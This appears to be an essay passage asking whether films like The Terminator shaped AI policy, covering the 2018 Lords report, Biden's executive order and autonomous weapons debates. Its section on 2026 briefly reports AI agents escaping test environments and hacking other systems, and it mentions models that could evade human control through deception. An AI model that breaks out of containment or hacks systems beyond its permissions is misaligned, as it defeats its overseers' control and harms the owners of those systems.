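British legislators treated fiction as a possible problem. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK*, which described AI in popular culture as "light-years away" from a more complex and mundane reality. Many AI researchers and other witnesses connected with the industry had told the committee that the public was too negative about AI, and they mostly blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting. Some added that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more immediate risks.

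The committee recorded several reasons to doubt this account. The Royal Society had found that people judged machine learning pragmatically, by asking who was using it, who would benefit and what would happen if it made a mistake. Journalists admitted to a commercial motive. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed that "twice as many people click on it". Other witnesses blamed researchers for exaggerating what AI could do in order to win grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter thought AI researchers were ultimately responsible for clarity and asked why they were not helping the media find the right stories.

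Some witnesses feared that AI would meet the same public hostility as GM crops. That precedent gives little support to the claim that Hollywood is to blame for public fear of AI, because fiction played almost no part in the worries about GM crops in Hughes and Kitzinger's focus groups. The committee attributed the hostility mainly to the belief that large corporations would get most of the benefit. More cheerful films would probably do little to help AI companies avoid a similar reaction.

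Witnesses also disagreed about what public engagement was for. Many researchers wanted it to build trust in AI, but others pointed out that some uses of AI would not deserve trust. The historian David Edgerton warned Parliament and the government against trying to make people embrace "changes that are dictated from above". The committee shared the worry about distorted stories but did not recommend doing anything about them. It concluded that the government should not intervene in how journalists report on AI or promote an entirely positive view of it, but should build public confidence in the use of AI and explain the risks.

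The worry may have had more influence on which risks the committee took seriously. In its summary, the committee called many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and described the real opportunities and risks as "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) objected that this dismissed superintelligent machines, which Stephen Hawking and others had feared. That objection has held up better than the summary. But the committee discussed superintelligence before setting it aside, and many AI researchers in 2018 also considered it remote, so its members could have reached that conclusion without the Terminator's influence.

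On weapons, the committee argued against the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomy, which counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine outside a film could meet that definition. It left out the simpler weapons that diplomats were discussing in Geneva, which can find and attack a target without understanding anything. The committee asked the government to align its definition with those of other countries, but the government declined.

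When the Lords debated the report that November, the Conservative peer Lord Suri said popular culture had "not helped", and named *The Terminator* and the *Avengers* films. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), he then turned to Xi Jinping's and Vladimir Putin's ambitions for AI. He evidently thought the films were misleading but that there were real reasons for concern about AI.

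### A complaint from the makers of Slaughterbots

The Future of Life Institute has also complained about the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky of the institute remarked that one appeared in every early article about its work. The institute objected to the image of an evil machine with a human shape, and it spread *Slaughterbots*, a film about killer drones, which offered an image it considered more accurate. Javorsky argued in Scientific American for making both dark and hopeful fiction, because people cannot reduce risks or steer towards good futures that they cannot imagine.

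The institute has since funded some hopeful stories. It ran a contest in which teams designed worlds with friendly AI, and in 2022 it helped start another for television scripts. In the winning script, a rare murder shakes a town where AI serves everyone equally. Vicsek and Pinter's students in Budapest, who struggled to describe a good future, might have found such stories useful. The script also shows why hopeful stories are hard to write, since its plot still depends on a murder.

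### Officials who mentioned films

The most quoted example of a film influencing AI policy is President Joe Biden's viewing of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Biden watched it one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). The report appeared on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Reed told the AP that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

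Two days later, another article in Fortune (2023) said the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed had not said that, and his sentence leaves open how worried Biden already was. He may well have meant it partly as a joke. The same Associated Press report described scientists briefing the president, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who talked about using AI to study the origins of the universe.

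The dates also make it unlikely that the film caused the order. Biden's staff had been dealing with AI for months, and he had met AI experts in San Francisco in June 2023, before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Nine days later, when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order.

The film could still have affected the content of the order or Biden's enthusiasm for it. One provision resembles the plot, since the order's definition of the most powerful models includes those that could evade human control through deception. But researchers had been writing about that danger for years, and the order also dealt with privacy, discrimination and workers, which are not what the plot is about. A draft from before the Camp David weekend that lacked the passage on deception would support the idea that the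 film influenced the order. Reed's remark is good evidence that the president saw the film and that his staff thought it worth mentioning, but weak evidence of anything more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other officials have borrowed vocabulary from films. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, coined the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the military's debate about autonomous weapons. Anyone who heard the phrase understood roughly what he meant, and it did not commit him to an answer. A search of hearing transcripts for names like Skynet would mostly find films used in this way.

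The British technology minister Paul Scully used the same film to play down a danger. Stuff quotes him as telling a London conference in 2023 that people who talk only about "some rogue, Terminator-style scenario" will miss the good that AI can do. He was objecting to focusing only on the end of humanity, but the comparison also makes the concern sound silly. His government still treated the danger as real. That November it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm.

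### Policy after the incidents of 2026

By 2026, governments could cite real incidents that people could understand without having heard of Skynet. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, which the state called a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). In December, Reuters reported that the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

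Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘Superintelligence’ Ban Would Criminalize Today’s AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The break-in two months before the bill was introduced supports part of the argument for such a law, but it does not show what a machine far cleverer than people would do. For that, supporters have to rely on reasoning like Bostrom's and on warnings from researchers and company leaders.

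Those warnings are enough to explain why a legislator would propose a ban, but films could still have made voters more willing to accept one. Films could matter more here than in California's lawsuit, because the ban targets something nobody has yet seen. A survey could test whether frequent viewers of science fiction support the bill more than other voters do, but Brewer and colleagues' results suggest that any difference would be small.

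### Would the weapons debate differ without The Terminator?

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre wondered "how debates on autonomous weapons would be different" if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films, and whether people would fear such machines at all. Mark Wolverton, who quoted the passage in his Undark review, answered the second question with "Possibly not."

The dates suggest that the films were not enough to start a debate. *The Terminator* came out in 1984. In the same decade, the US Navy developed an anti-ship missile that could search for a target on its own, which Wolverton calls technically the first fully operational autonomous weapon. Israel later built the Harpy, a drone that circles over enemy territory and destroys any radar it detects. Neither weapon led to a mass campaign. One began almost thirty years after the film, once the United States had sent thousands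 of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan and some roboticists had begun to warn about the next step.

People have tried to ban many weapons without help from a famous film. Scharre's table of earlier attempts goes back to poisoned arrows and crossbows. According to Tech Policy Press, fear of extreme risks has often led to arms control, as with the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. Campaigners won a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but they could point to thousands of maimed people. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had almost no known victims to cite in 2013, so they may have needed fiction more.

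Blinding lasers are a fairer comparison. In 1995 governments banned them under the same convention, by the same consensus rule, before any army had used them in battle. The campaign succeeded even though there were hardly any victims and no film like *The Terminator* about blinding lasers. This is only one case, and armies had less to lose by giving up these lasers than autonomous weapons. But that difference also explains the deadlock in Geneva better than a film does.

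The main arguments for a treaty on autonomous weapons come from the laws of war. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and somebody must be responsible when an attack goes wrong. Lawyers would have asked how a machine fits into these rules even if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*.

Without the films, the debate would most likely have used different language and pictures. The campaign might have chosen a duller name and attracted less coverage in its first years, and its critics would have needed a different insult. Experts would also have had one less misunderstanding to clear up. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Scharre asked listeners to imagine the humanoid robot from the films and "then just throw that away", and compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars instead. But a reviewer for Lawfare complained that hardly a page of Scharre's own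 book, *Army of None*, goes by without mentioning a film, and thought that films "can distort rather than illustrate".
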